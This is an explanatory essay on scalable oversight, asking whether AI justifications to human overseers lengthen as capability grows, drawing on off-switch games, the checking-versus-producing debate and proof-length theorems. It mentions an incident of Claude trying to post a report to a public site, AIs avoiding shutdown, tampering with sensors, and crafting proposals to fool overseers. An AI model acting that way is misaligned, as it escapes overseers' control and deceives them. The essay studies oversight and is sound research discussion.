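# Do explanations to a human overseer get longer as AI systems become more capable?

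## What the question asks

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the basic case, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions of its own, proposes an action and asks a person, the overseer, for approval. The overseer has limited time to approve, reject or correct the proposal. If the agent knows more and reasons further, the overseer may not see why the proposal is good and will need some justification for it. Researchers disagree about what happens to that justification as the capability gap widens, that is, as the system's ability on a task further exceeds the overseer's. Some think the justification grows without limit, while others think the overseer can usually decide based on something short, or can easily check the proposal without following the reasoning behind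 it.

Software developers already face a small version of this all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

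Anthropic had an interest in these figures, which it published to justify replacing the prompts with an automated filter, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The commands were also easy to recognise as dangerous, which suggests that most of the testers didn't check them properly. This shows how little attention an overseer can give in practice. The dispute about explanations concerns a harder case, where the overseer spends all the time they have checking and still can't tell whether something is dangerous.

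### Deferring to someone who has not understood

Some proposed designs build deference into the way an agent chooses. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be positive or negative, and the robot is unsure of U. Switching off is worth 0. If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is never worse for the robot, because the human blocks the action when U is negative. But if the human approves with a fixed probability p, whatever U is, waiting is worth p times the expected value of U, and the robot does at least as well by acting or switching itself off, whichever has the higher expected value.

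Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Asking an overseer who can tell the two cases apart raises it to 7. Asking one who approves 97% of actions, good or bad, lowers it slightly, to 3.88. If the overseer judges correctly with probability q in either case, the expected value of asking is 10q − 3, so asking is better than acting at once only if q is above 0.7.

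Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because a toddler could hardly understand what was wrong with the driving. The worry is that AI could become so much more capable than adults that they would be in the toddler's position.

In the original off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and lets the AI hold private information. In optimal play, even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human then sometimes avoids shutdown. Communication doesn't always fix this, and a limited channel between the two can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel.

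Other designs have the agent call on a mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, construct an idealised agent that keeps enough models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. When the mentor might do much better than that, or when every option has the worst possible value in some model, the agent lets the mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a related guarantee for settings where some errors are irreversible, and show that the number of questions grows more slowly than the time the agent runs. Both results limit how often the agent asks, but not how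 long the mentor needs to understand each question.

In Cohen and Hutter's scheme, the mentor doesn't need to follow the agent's reasoning, because the mentor chooses the action. Approving an agent's proposal is a different job, and Cohen and Hutter mention its danger. People may trust a mentor never to stumble into a complicated disaster, because it is complicated. But the same mentor may fail to recognise the disaster when an agent proposes the steps that lead to it, and then the mentor's approval is almost no evidence that the proposal is safe.

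### Inferential distance

The gap between the two parties is usually called inferential distance, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. *Inferential Distance*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the number of steps or concepts that two people must come to share before one can get a given point across to the other.

Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. Physicists see why this is a strong argument because they know the history of physics from Newton to Einstein, but to someone without that background it is only a mildly interesting remark. The biologist would first have to explain why simplicity counts as evidence, and perhaps explain something more basic before that. Yudkowsky says that an argument has to start from what the audience already accepts, and that when explanations fail,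 the explainer has usually gone back one step when two or more were needed. He attributes this habit to life in small prehistoric bands, where hardly anyone's knowledge was more than one step away from anyone else's, though this origin is conjecture and the concept doesn't depend on it.

Inferential distance depends on both the claim and the listener. The same sentence may take one explanatory step for one overseer and several dozen for another, where a step is an inference or fact that the overseer can accept or reject without further help. Inferential distance is also different from the capability gap. The biologist's baffled listener may be as clever as the physicist and lack only background, which a person can learn once and use again. Part of the disagreement is over whether the overseer of a much more capable system would lack background or something harder to supply.

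### Three lengths, and the factors of a large number

Discussions of "how long the explanation is" tend to conflate three things. The derivation is the whole chain of reasoning or computation the system used to reach its conclusion. An explanation is a set of steps that lets the overseer see why the conclusion holds. A check is a procedure by which the overseer learns whether the conclusion holds, with or without learning why.

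A calculation from 1903 illustrates the distinction. The number 2^67 − 1 is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had concluded in the nineteenth century that it was composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers, but his method could not produce the factors. Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University found them.

Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes how he factored the number. He first searched the natural numbers up to sixteen million for a factor and found none. Then he looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², since that factors into (x − y)(x + y). He worked out which remainders x could leave on division by 67², 8, 5, 7, 13 and 81, and one combination of these left only candidates of the form 1,323,536,760n + 1,160,932,384. Eliminating more candidates left n = 287, which gives x = 381,015,982,504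 and therefore both factors. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reports that the mathematician E. T. Bell asked Cole in 1911 how long this had taken. Cole answered "Three years of Sundays," or roughly 150 working days.

That work was the derivation. The explanation in Cole's article takes about three pages, because he could leave out nearly all of the work, and a number theorist could follow it in one sitting. A reader unfamiliar with remainders of this kind would need a much longer explanation.

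The check is this multiplication:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) retells the story of how Cole raised 2 to the 67th power on one side of a blackboard, subtracted 1, multiplied two factors of the result on the other side, and sat down to applause, having said nothing for almost an hour. The story goes back to a book that Bell published decades later, so the silence may be exaggerated. The multiplication is easy to confirm by hand, with 108 single-digit products and some addition. Working through it shows that the number is composite, but not how Cole found the factors.

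The three lengths can also change separately. The derivation once took years, but ThatsMaths notes that ordinary mathematical software now finds the same factors almost instantly, while the multiplication is as long as it ever was. One example can't show how often this happens, and factoring is a favourable case, because a claim that a number is *prime* comes with no pair of factors to multiply. Whether checking is generally easier than producing is a separate dispute.

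### Content and warrant

Suppose an overseer has to choose among k options, and both the overseer and the AI already have the list. The AI can then state its recommendation in log₂(k) bits, which is one bit for yes or no, three for a choice among eight, and about twenty for a choice among a million. This length doesn't depend on how much more capable the AI is than the overseer, as long as the overseer knows what each option means. If the AI proposes something nobody had thought of, it has to describe it first, and the description may be long. The dispute is about the recommendation's warrant, which is whatever entitles the overseer to believe it.

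Lucas's results illustrate the difference. Cole reports that Lucas's calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. Each claim is one bit of information, and a reader in 1903 had the same reason to believe both, which was the word of an excellent mathematician who had done a long calculation. Cole's factors confirmed the first claim. In 1911 Ralph Ernest Powers, an American amateur, found that 2^89 − 1 is prime, so Lucas's second claim was false. A reader relying on Lucas's word could not have known which claim was true.

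Warrant can come from an explanation, a check, the adviser's record of being right, or a procedure such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. It need not cover everything that went into the conclusion. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An overseer only needs to know that the site is public to refuse. That fact is decision-relevant, meaning it would change which option the overseer chooses, and it takes one sentence to state. This case involved no significant capability gap, since any employee would have seen the problem. People dispute whether the decision-relevant facts remain few, and whether the overseer can still understand them, when the system is far more capable than the overseer.

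### Growing and bounded regimes

For a given overseer, kind of task and standard of adequacy (say, that the overseer decides correctly 95 times in 100), let L(g) be the length of the shortest explanation or check that meets the standard at a capability gap of g. The disagreement is about how L(g) changes as g grows. In the growing regime, for any limit on the length a person can work through, there is some gap beyond which even the shortest adequate justification is too long. In the bounded regime, L(g) stays level, or grows so slowly that a person can still work through it. For example, a justification that gained one step each time the gap doubled would count as bounded even though it would eventually pass any limit, because in practice it would stay short enough to check.

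The time an overseer needs depends mostly on how fast explanations lengthen as the capability gap widens, as another invented example shows. In this example, the gap is measured in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, and an overseer level with the system needs ten explanatory steps of one minute each. If every 100 points of gap add one step, a gap of 1,000 points requires 20 steps and a gap of 2,000 requires 30. If every 100 points double the number of steps instead, the first gap requires 10,240 steps, about a month of full-time work, and the second requires more than ten million, about twenty years of round-the-clock work.

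All of these numbers are finite. A computer that reached its conclusion did so in finitely many steps, so a sufficiently patient person could retrace them, but that doesn't help an overseer who has only an afternoon.

The answer may well differ between kinds of task. It may also differ between explanations and checks for the same task. If explanations get longer but checks don't, an overseer could still confirm conclusions long after becoming unable to follow the reasons for them.

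L(g) is hard to measure because the text that is easiest to count, the long chain of intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers, is not the text L(g) is meant to measure. Longer traces can also look like deeper thought. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested whether trace length follows problem difficulty, and found that it did to some extent on problems close to the training data but not on structurally different ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten reasoning models on mathematical and scientific questions and found that, within the same question, shorter traces were more often correct. The share of failed steps in a trace predicted correctness better than its length did. These are correlations, and they don't show that cutting a trace short would improve it.

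*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) examined models' internal states as they wrote, because a longer output might come from more of the same process or from a different one. On competitive programming problems, every model's internal states followed less direct paths when the task was harder. The reasoning models differed from comparable ordinary models only after a correction for length, and the effect was weaker on other kinds of task. So there may be a real difference in how reasoning models handle hard problems, but counting words won't reveal it. A reasoning trace is also only a partial record of the derivation, and it isn't written to use the fewest steps that would satisfy a particular overseer. That number could be far smaller than the number of steps in the trace, or larger if the overseer lacks the background.

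## The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

Most of the public argument about how L(g) behaves takes place in essays by AI safety researchers and in the comments under them, and it involves very few measurements. It usually turns into the simpler question of whether checking a piece of work ("verification") is easier than producing it ("generation"). If verification is much easier, people can delegate work they could never have done themselves and still find out whether the result is good.

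Whether checking is easier than producing doesn't settle how L(g) behaves, because checking can take far less work than producing and still take more than the overseer can do. The bounded regime holds only if checking stays within the overseer's capacity, however much work went into the proposal.

### Plans whose results only the AI can foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 30 is about whether humans can check an AI's plan for what he calls a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example, which he doesn't advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act has to be something people can't already do, so the AI's plan must rest on knowledge they lack, at the very least the knowledge that its steps lead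 to the intended result. People then can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else the steps will lead to. He concludes that there is no AI output that would achieve a pivotal act and that humans could safely use after checking it.

The claim covers only pivotal acts, not every useful thing an AI might produce. Even for pivotal acts, it is doubtful that people can't check a plan just because they couldn't have found it. Nobody knew the factors of 2^67 − 1 before Cole found them, but afterwards anyone could confirm them within an hour. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that a plan is different because the overseer needs to know about *all* its results, including those nobody thought to ask about. That seems right, but it means the difficulty comes from the breadth of the question as well as from the AI's superior knowledge. Yudkowsky himself says that you couldn't give such a guarantee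 about a human who was as smart as you and trying to fool you, even though there is no capability gap in that case.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim is probably wrong, because checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. He also doubts that safety depends on a single pivotal act, since AI systems could lower the risk by contributing to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) or by demonstrating the danger convincingly. An overseer would then check many papers and experiments, each with its own evidence, rather than one plan to change the world.

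But Christiano doesn't think people can check everything. In a footnote he describes an AI that tampers with the sensors people rely on, exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. He also mentions harmful actions that have no visible consequences for years. So he and Yudkowsky agree that people can't reliably check some proposals, but disagree about whether anyone would need to rely on them.

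### Anything explicable can be explained, eventually

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct design, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics they don't know. They could still check that it works without an explanation, by switching it on and feeling the air. They could also learn the physics, given a few years and a good teacher.

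The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He reasons that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and that the brain is such a computer. In his view, a more advanced mind might be faster or hold more at once, but people can make up for that with their own machines. He considers the claim that some things are explicable to such a mind but never to humans little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

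If Deutsch is right, a person could understand any explanation given enough time. The bounded regime requires a single amount of time that is enough for every explanation. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest whole number. So even if Deutsch is right, some explanations may take longer to understand than an overseer has.

Two ideas in Deutsch's book might still help the overseer. He thinks good explanations have "reach", meaning they cover far more than the problem they were invented for, so the years spent learning physics help with understanding refrigerators and engines as well as air conditioners. This should keep explanations short when a plan works because of a general law, but it helps less when the plan works because a hundred thousand particular facts happen to fit together. The overseer could also use machines to make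 up for limited speed and memory, as Deutsch suggests. But if a machine goes through most of the steps, the overseer needs some reason to trust it.

### The program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking is easier than producing. He thinks people get it from thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, which would make checking their solutions easier than producing them. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier in general.

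His counterexample is about whether a computer program halts or runs forever. Producing a program that halts is trivial, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general, which follows from work Alan Turing published in 1936. If a program H could always determine whether a program halts on a given input, we could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D would then run forever if H outputs yes and halt if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs that D halts, and halts if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

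The halting example proves that checking is not always easier than producing. It is less clear whether the example applies to overseers because, as several commenters pointed out, the two tasks don't match. The producer needs to write only one program, which can be as simple as they like, while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. A program without loops or recursion, for instance, always halts, and a reader can easily see that it does.

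One commenter offered a better example: anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. This is Cole's problem in reverse. The check becomes easy again if the producer, who knows the factors, shares them. Much of what looks hard to check may be hard only because the producer has withheld information like this or has none to share.

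Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (2018), compare the task of finding true statements about a program with the matching task of checking statements supplied to it. They prove that the tasks are equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite, and that finding is harder when it is infinite. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result to other properties of what programs do, so even the checker will fail on some programs.

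Wentworth responds that the mismatch exists in practice too. Checking is hard when the checker has to be ready for anything, as an overseer facing a possible adversary does. He thinks the everyday cases in which checking seems easy are the ones people choose to outsource, because they can see whether the job was done.

### Reviewers, shoppers and spectators

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, collected everyday cases where checking is easier than producing in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't have played in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't have built. Companies judge employees in much less time than the employees spend working, and Leike thinks promotions and firings would be close to random if these judgments didn't work.

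His most detailed case is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes at least a few months of full-time work, say 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on whether to accept or reject them 77% of the time.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since both committees may miss the same flaw. Leike calls the agreement rate incredibly high for so little reviewing effort, and concludes that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The figures better support the weaker claim that the reviews contain some real signal.

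The bigger difficulty is that review time may grow with the size of the work. The 12 hours of review are 1.2% of the time it took to write the paper. If that ratio held for an AI project equivalent to 100,000 hours of human research, the review would take 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks. Evaluation would still take less than one-eightieth as much work as generation, but L(g) would keep growing. For the bounded regime, the ratio has to keep falling as the work gets larger. It does for a football match, where the score is just as easy to read however good the players are. Whether it does for research is an open question.

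Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of bad ones. Someone could plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also asks whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer can't run it. When running the code is dangerous, he thinks rewriting it from scratch may be quicker than reviewing it. This is a large exception, because several of his examples of checking being easier depend on watching the thing work.

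In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he describes giving human evaluators AI assistance. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that checking is easier than producing in alignment research too, which is why he hopes to automate much of it. He argues, among other things, that if good alignment research were as hard to recognise as to produce, a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else either. Critics replied that human authors make honest mistakes but don't usually select unsafe proposals for their ability to pass review, something readers of human work rely on without noticing.

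### Not knowing what to look for

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which gives his best guess at where he and Christiano differ. This time his example was ordinary shopping. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the fridge, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a defect that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because he didn't know to look for the defect when he bought the object, the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He sees the person delegating as the bottleneck, and he expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI. He gives roughly zero probability to Christiano being right about this, but still thinks outsourcing most alignment work to AI has a significant chance of succeeding.

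This matters for L(g) because counting the steps in an explanation assumes that somebody has picked the right question to explain. Elsewhere Wentworth writes that expertise in most fields is largely knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to. A programmer's customer can see that the program runs, but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it.

The argument's strength depends on what the buyer is trying to find out. Wentworth says he couldn't check whether a particular fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, since he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. But that would be true however simple the fridge, so it isn't evidence that L(g) grows with the capability gap. A commenter pointed out that buyers don't need the best product, only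 one that improves their lives, given the time they can spend choosing. The commenter also said that looking into popular products mostly turns up good features they hadn't noticed.

One of Wentworth's own examples also suggests a solution. He and Christiano have argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which Wentworth considers a bad design that buyers fail to recognise. One sentence can explain the defect: the machine blows air out of the room, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who would never have thought to ask about this can understand it in a few seconds. An adviser who knows more than the buyer and wants to help can raise the question and answer it, but a salesman may not mention the defect.

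Wentworth says his claim about household goods is testable, but that testing it would take deep research into many products. Nobody in the discussion had done that research. One commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers, and another took the disagreement as strong evidence that they usually don't.

### Rejecting what cannot be checked and asking again

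Christiano's main reply to the halting example is that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. Hardly anyone believes they are, but no one can rule it out without further assumptions. Christiano would say "try again". He only has to recognise the easy cases, and a producer who wants approval has a reason to supply them.

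If an overseer follows the rule of rejecting proposals when unsure, wrongly rejecting a good one loses only that proposal, but the rule gives no protection when the overseer feels sure and is wrong. Wentworth thinks an adversary would look for exactly the proposals that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. The rule also depends on overseers refusing when they should, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

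Asking again also becomes riskier as good proposals with short justifications become rarer. Suppose each attempt has a probability a of producing a good proposal that the overseer can check in time, and a probability b of producing a bad one that the overseer wrongly accepts. The overseer rejects everything else and keeps asking until something passes. The proposal that passes is bad with probability b/(a + b). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.001, that is about 0.2%. If a falls to 0.001 because good proposals with short justifications have become rare, it is 50%, even though the overseer is no more careless than before.

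The overseer can avoid this by giving up after a fixed number of attempts. With ten attempts and the second pair of values, the overseer accepts a bad proposal about 1% of the time and accepts no proposal 98% of the time. So the rule protects against unchecked errors, as long as the overseer is willing to end up without a proposal.

How much a strict overseer loses by approving only proposals that can be justified in the time available depends on how many good proposals take longer than that to justify. Suppose that 80 of every 100 proposals are good and that the overseer has a day for each. If nine in ten of the good ones can be justified in a day, the overseer gets the benefit of 72. If only one in ten can, the overseer gets 8, while a competitor who approves everything gets all 80, along with the 20 bad ones. If the harm from those 20 takes years to appear, the competitor will look far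 more successful in the meantime. This would put pressure on the strict overseer to relax the rule when checking is hardest.

Leike openly accepts this drawback. He imagines an AI that can't give evidence for its "intuition" that a certain number is prime, but writes code that relies on it. The evaluator points out the missing evidence and rejects the code, whether or not the intuition was right. People then have to use slower code or do the task themselves. Leike calls this loss an alignment tax, and thinks that even a large one might be tolerable in automated alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market. He also argues that rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, because more computing power can produce more proposals. But generating more won't help if every proposal that achieves the goal has a long warrant.

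Christiano also replies that AI systems could look for the flaws. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because an attacker can hide one anywhere, but confirming a real hole is usually easy once someone points to it. He looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking C code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone showed it to them. Mathematics has similar cases, such as Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood published a map on which its method failed.

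Wentworth objected that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that people can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and look in fields where the truth eventually comes out. Someone can prove that a program is vulnerable by breaking into it, even if he can't follow their argument. His answer is close to a proposal for measuring L(g), at least for claims that a flaw exists.

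A claim that *no* flaw exists is harder to check. A commenter asked Christiano what good it does to fix one flaw after another if nobody can trust the AI when it reports that everything is fine. A critic's silence is evidence that a proposal has no serious flaw only if the critic would have found and reported one. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano hopes that developers can use training to select AI systems that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals, instead of relying on the systems' goodwill. Debate between AI systems is a more detailed version of this idea.

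### Where the positions part

An example that Leike takes from work on getting AI systems to report what they know illustrates the remaining disagreement. An AI predicts biological processes extremely well but can't explain them to people, and it uses this ability to design a drug. A laboratory can confirm in a few days that the molecule is the intended one, and a trial can show over some months whether it treats the disease, but neither will reveal a side effect that takes twenty years to appear. Whether the proposal can be checked therefore depends on which question about the drug is being asked.

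Yudkowsky and Wentworth think the properties that matter most are like the slow side effect, in that they require nothing to go wrong anywhere, including in ways the overseer hasn't thought of. Christiano and Leike think enough of the valuable work, especially in research, depends on properties like the first two, and that people can usually replace a plan they can't check with one they can. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), starts from this variation in how easily properties can be checked. He focuses especially on whether people can tell when alignment research is good enough, and observes that some parts of it seem easier to evaluate than others.

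Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how many errors an overseer can miss. Wentworth says that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he argues, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write papers under that standard either, and that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He seems to be right about ordinary work, where people can correct mistakes later. But if an overseer has an independent 95% chance of stopping each of a hundred harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is more than 99%. If one is enough for a catastrophe, the standard has to be far higher, and the explanation length L(g) is greater at every gap g.

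The other disagreement is about whether the AI is trying to help. In an exchange with Leike, one commenter imagined that 2^200 possible alignment proposals would look promising to a reviewer but only 2^100 of them would be correct. An AI that picked at random among the promising ones would almost never pick a correct one. Another participant replied that the same count applies to human researchers, yet it isn't true that nearly all of their persuasive proposals are worthless. This is probably because human researchers mostly aim at the truth, as an honest AI would. An honest AI could also tell the overseer about the air conditioner's hose, or admit that it had no evidence about side effects that might appear after twenty years.

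Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, though his title indicates that he doesn't think the same will necessarily hold for later ones. If overseers had good grounds to believe a system was honest, they could accept a short answer to a question whose full justification would take years. They would need to establish honesty once for each new system rather than for every proposal. But calling a system honest is a claim about how it will behave in situations nobody has tested, and a more capable system would be better at faking honesty.

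## Theorems about how long a justification must be

Logicians can sometimes prove that a claim has no short justification. Examples can't show this, because there may be a short one that nobody has thought of. The justifications logicians study are formal proofs, which are lists of statements that are each an axiom or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A simple program can check such a proof line by line, so an overseer who accepts the axioms and rules doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it, but the proof must be short enough to check in full.

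If our axioms prove nothing false, no program can calculate, for every statement about whole numbers, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. With such a program, we could find out whether any statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to the limit. We could then also find out whether any given program halts, because writing out the run of a program that halts proves that it does. Turing showed that no program can determine this for all programs.

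### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel claimed that moving to a stronger system can shorten some of these proofs enormously. He compared a series of systems of arithmetic. The weakest covers only numbers, the next adds sets of numbers, the next adds sets of those sets, and so on. His speed-up theorem is that for any function f that a program can compute, such as 2^n, some statements provable in both a weaker and a stronger system have a proof of length n in the stronger one, but only proofs longer than f(n) in the weaker one.

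Gödel never published a proof of his theorem, as the logician Samuel Buss recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Others later proved it for length measured in symbols. Gödel had measured it in steps, and Buss gave the first publicly known proof of that version in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

When length is measured in symbols, the argument is short if the stronger system is the weaker one plus an axiom A that the weaker one can't prove. For any statement B, the stronger system can prove "A or B" in a few lines, since A is an axiom. In the weaker system, proving "A or B" means deriving B from the assumption that A is false. If f limited how much longer this second proof could be, we could decide which statements follow from that assumption by searching all proofs up to the limit. No program can decide this for a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic.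 So for some B, the weaker system's shortest proof of "A or B" exceeds the limit.

A well-known example is the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If the statement had such a proof, Peano arithmetic would contradict itself, because it could also prove that this proof exists. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it too, but only by something like going through every shorter string of symbols and checking that none is a proof. The argument in this paragraph is far shorter because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself.

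Harvey Friedman found less artificial examples. One is a statement about sequences of trees (branching diagrams). The length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below, but it has a short proof in a system whose statements can also be about sets of numbers.

### Boolos's curious inference

George Boolos's *A Curious Inference* (1987) contains an example simple enough to follow in full. It has five premises, which Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) restate in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, and they look like this if we write x + 1 for whatever comes after x:

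- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- 1 has the property D
- if x has the property D, so does x + 1

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D.

The function f grows extremely fast. f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y, and f(3, y) is an exponential tower of y twos. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, which *Some more curious inferences* describes as larger than any whole number likely to come up in science, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

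First-order logic can make general claims about things but not about properties or sets of things. The obvious first-order proof applies the last premise over and over: 1 has D, so 2 has D, so 3 has D, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos proved that no first-order derivation in a standard textbook system has fewer than f(4, 4) symbols. Lemmas, which usually shorten proofs, don't help enough. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the necessary lemma is about properties in general, so first-order logic can't express it.

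Second-order logic can, and there the proof is short. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. Call row x safe if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Row 1 is safe, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is 2 more than the one before.
2. If row x is safe, so is row x + 1. Its first value is 2, and each later value comes from applying row x to the value before, which is in N.
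3. Using step 2 four times shows that row 5 is safe, so f(5, 5) is in N.
4. The things with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

Boolos's version takes a few pages when written out formally. It uses step 2 four times in place of a number of steps too large to write down. The proof needs one extra principle, comprehension, by which any property we can define determines a set the proof can refer to.

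Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated theorem provers that work in higher-order logic. The provers couldn't solve it unaided, but once a person had supplied definitions of "inductive" and of f(x, y) belonging to N, several found the necessary lemmas and completed a short proof. In one version the prover E took a few milliseconds. The 2026 paper on teaching logic still describes a person supplying the key definition.

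A justification can be long just because nobody has found the right concept, even if that concept takes only a line or two to state. The justification an AI gives may therefore be much longer than L(g).

### Accepting a new axiom

In both examples, the proof is enormous only if the overseer's premises stay fixed. A proof of Boolos's conclusion takes only a few pages for someone who accepts the comprehension principle, but is too long for anyone who refuses to reason about sets to finish reading. Most people accept something like this principle without noticing. They would say that D holds of 1, and of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, so it holds of every number, including f(5, 5).

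Someone who expects explanations to get longer could reply that moving to a stronger system only postpones the problem. The stronger system has its own long proofs, which a still stronger system shortens, and this series has no end. A more capable AI might keep proposing new axioms, and the overseer would have to accept each one to keep the proofs short.

But the problem here is more about whether the overseer has reason to believe the new axiom than about length. The axiom may take one line to state, but if it adds anything, the old axioms can't prove it. The fact that it shortens proofs isn't evidence for it either, since adding "0 = 1" to the axioms would give every statement a short proof, including every false one. An overseer who relies on Peano arithmetic already has reason to believe it is consistent, and so can easily accept its consistency as an axiom. The overseer would need some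 other reason to believe an unfamiliar axiom proposed by an AI.

A wider capability gap also doesn't require stronger axioms. Cole and his audience shared all the premises they needed, and so do a programmer and an AI that finds a bug in the program. The theorem shows that some statements have enormous proofs from fixed premises, but not how often an overseer's decision depends on such a statement. Nobody would ask about most of the "A or B" statements in the argument above. Very long proofs do turn up in practice, including some found by computer, but a missing axiom need not be the reason for their length.

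### The counting argument and faithful explanations

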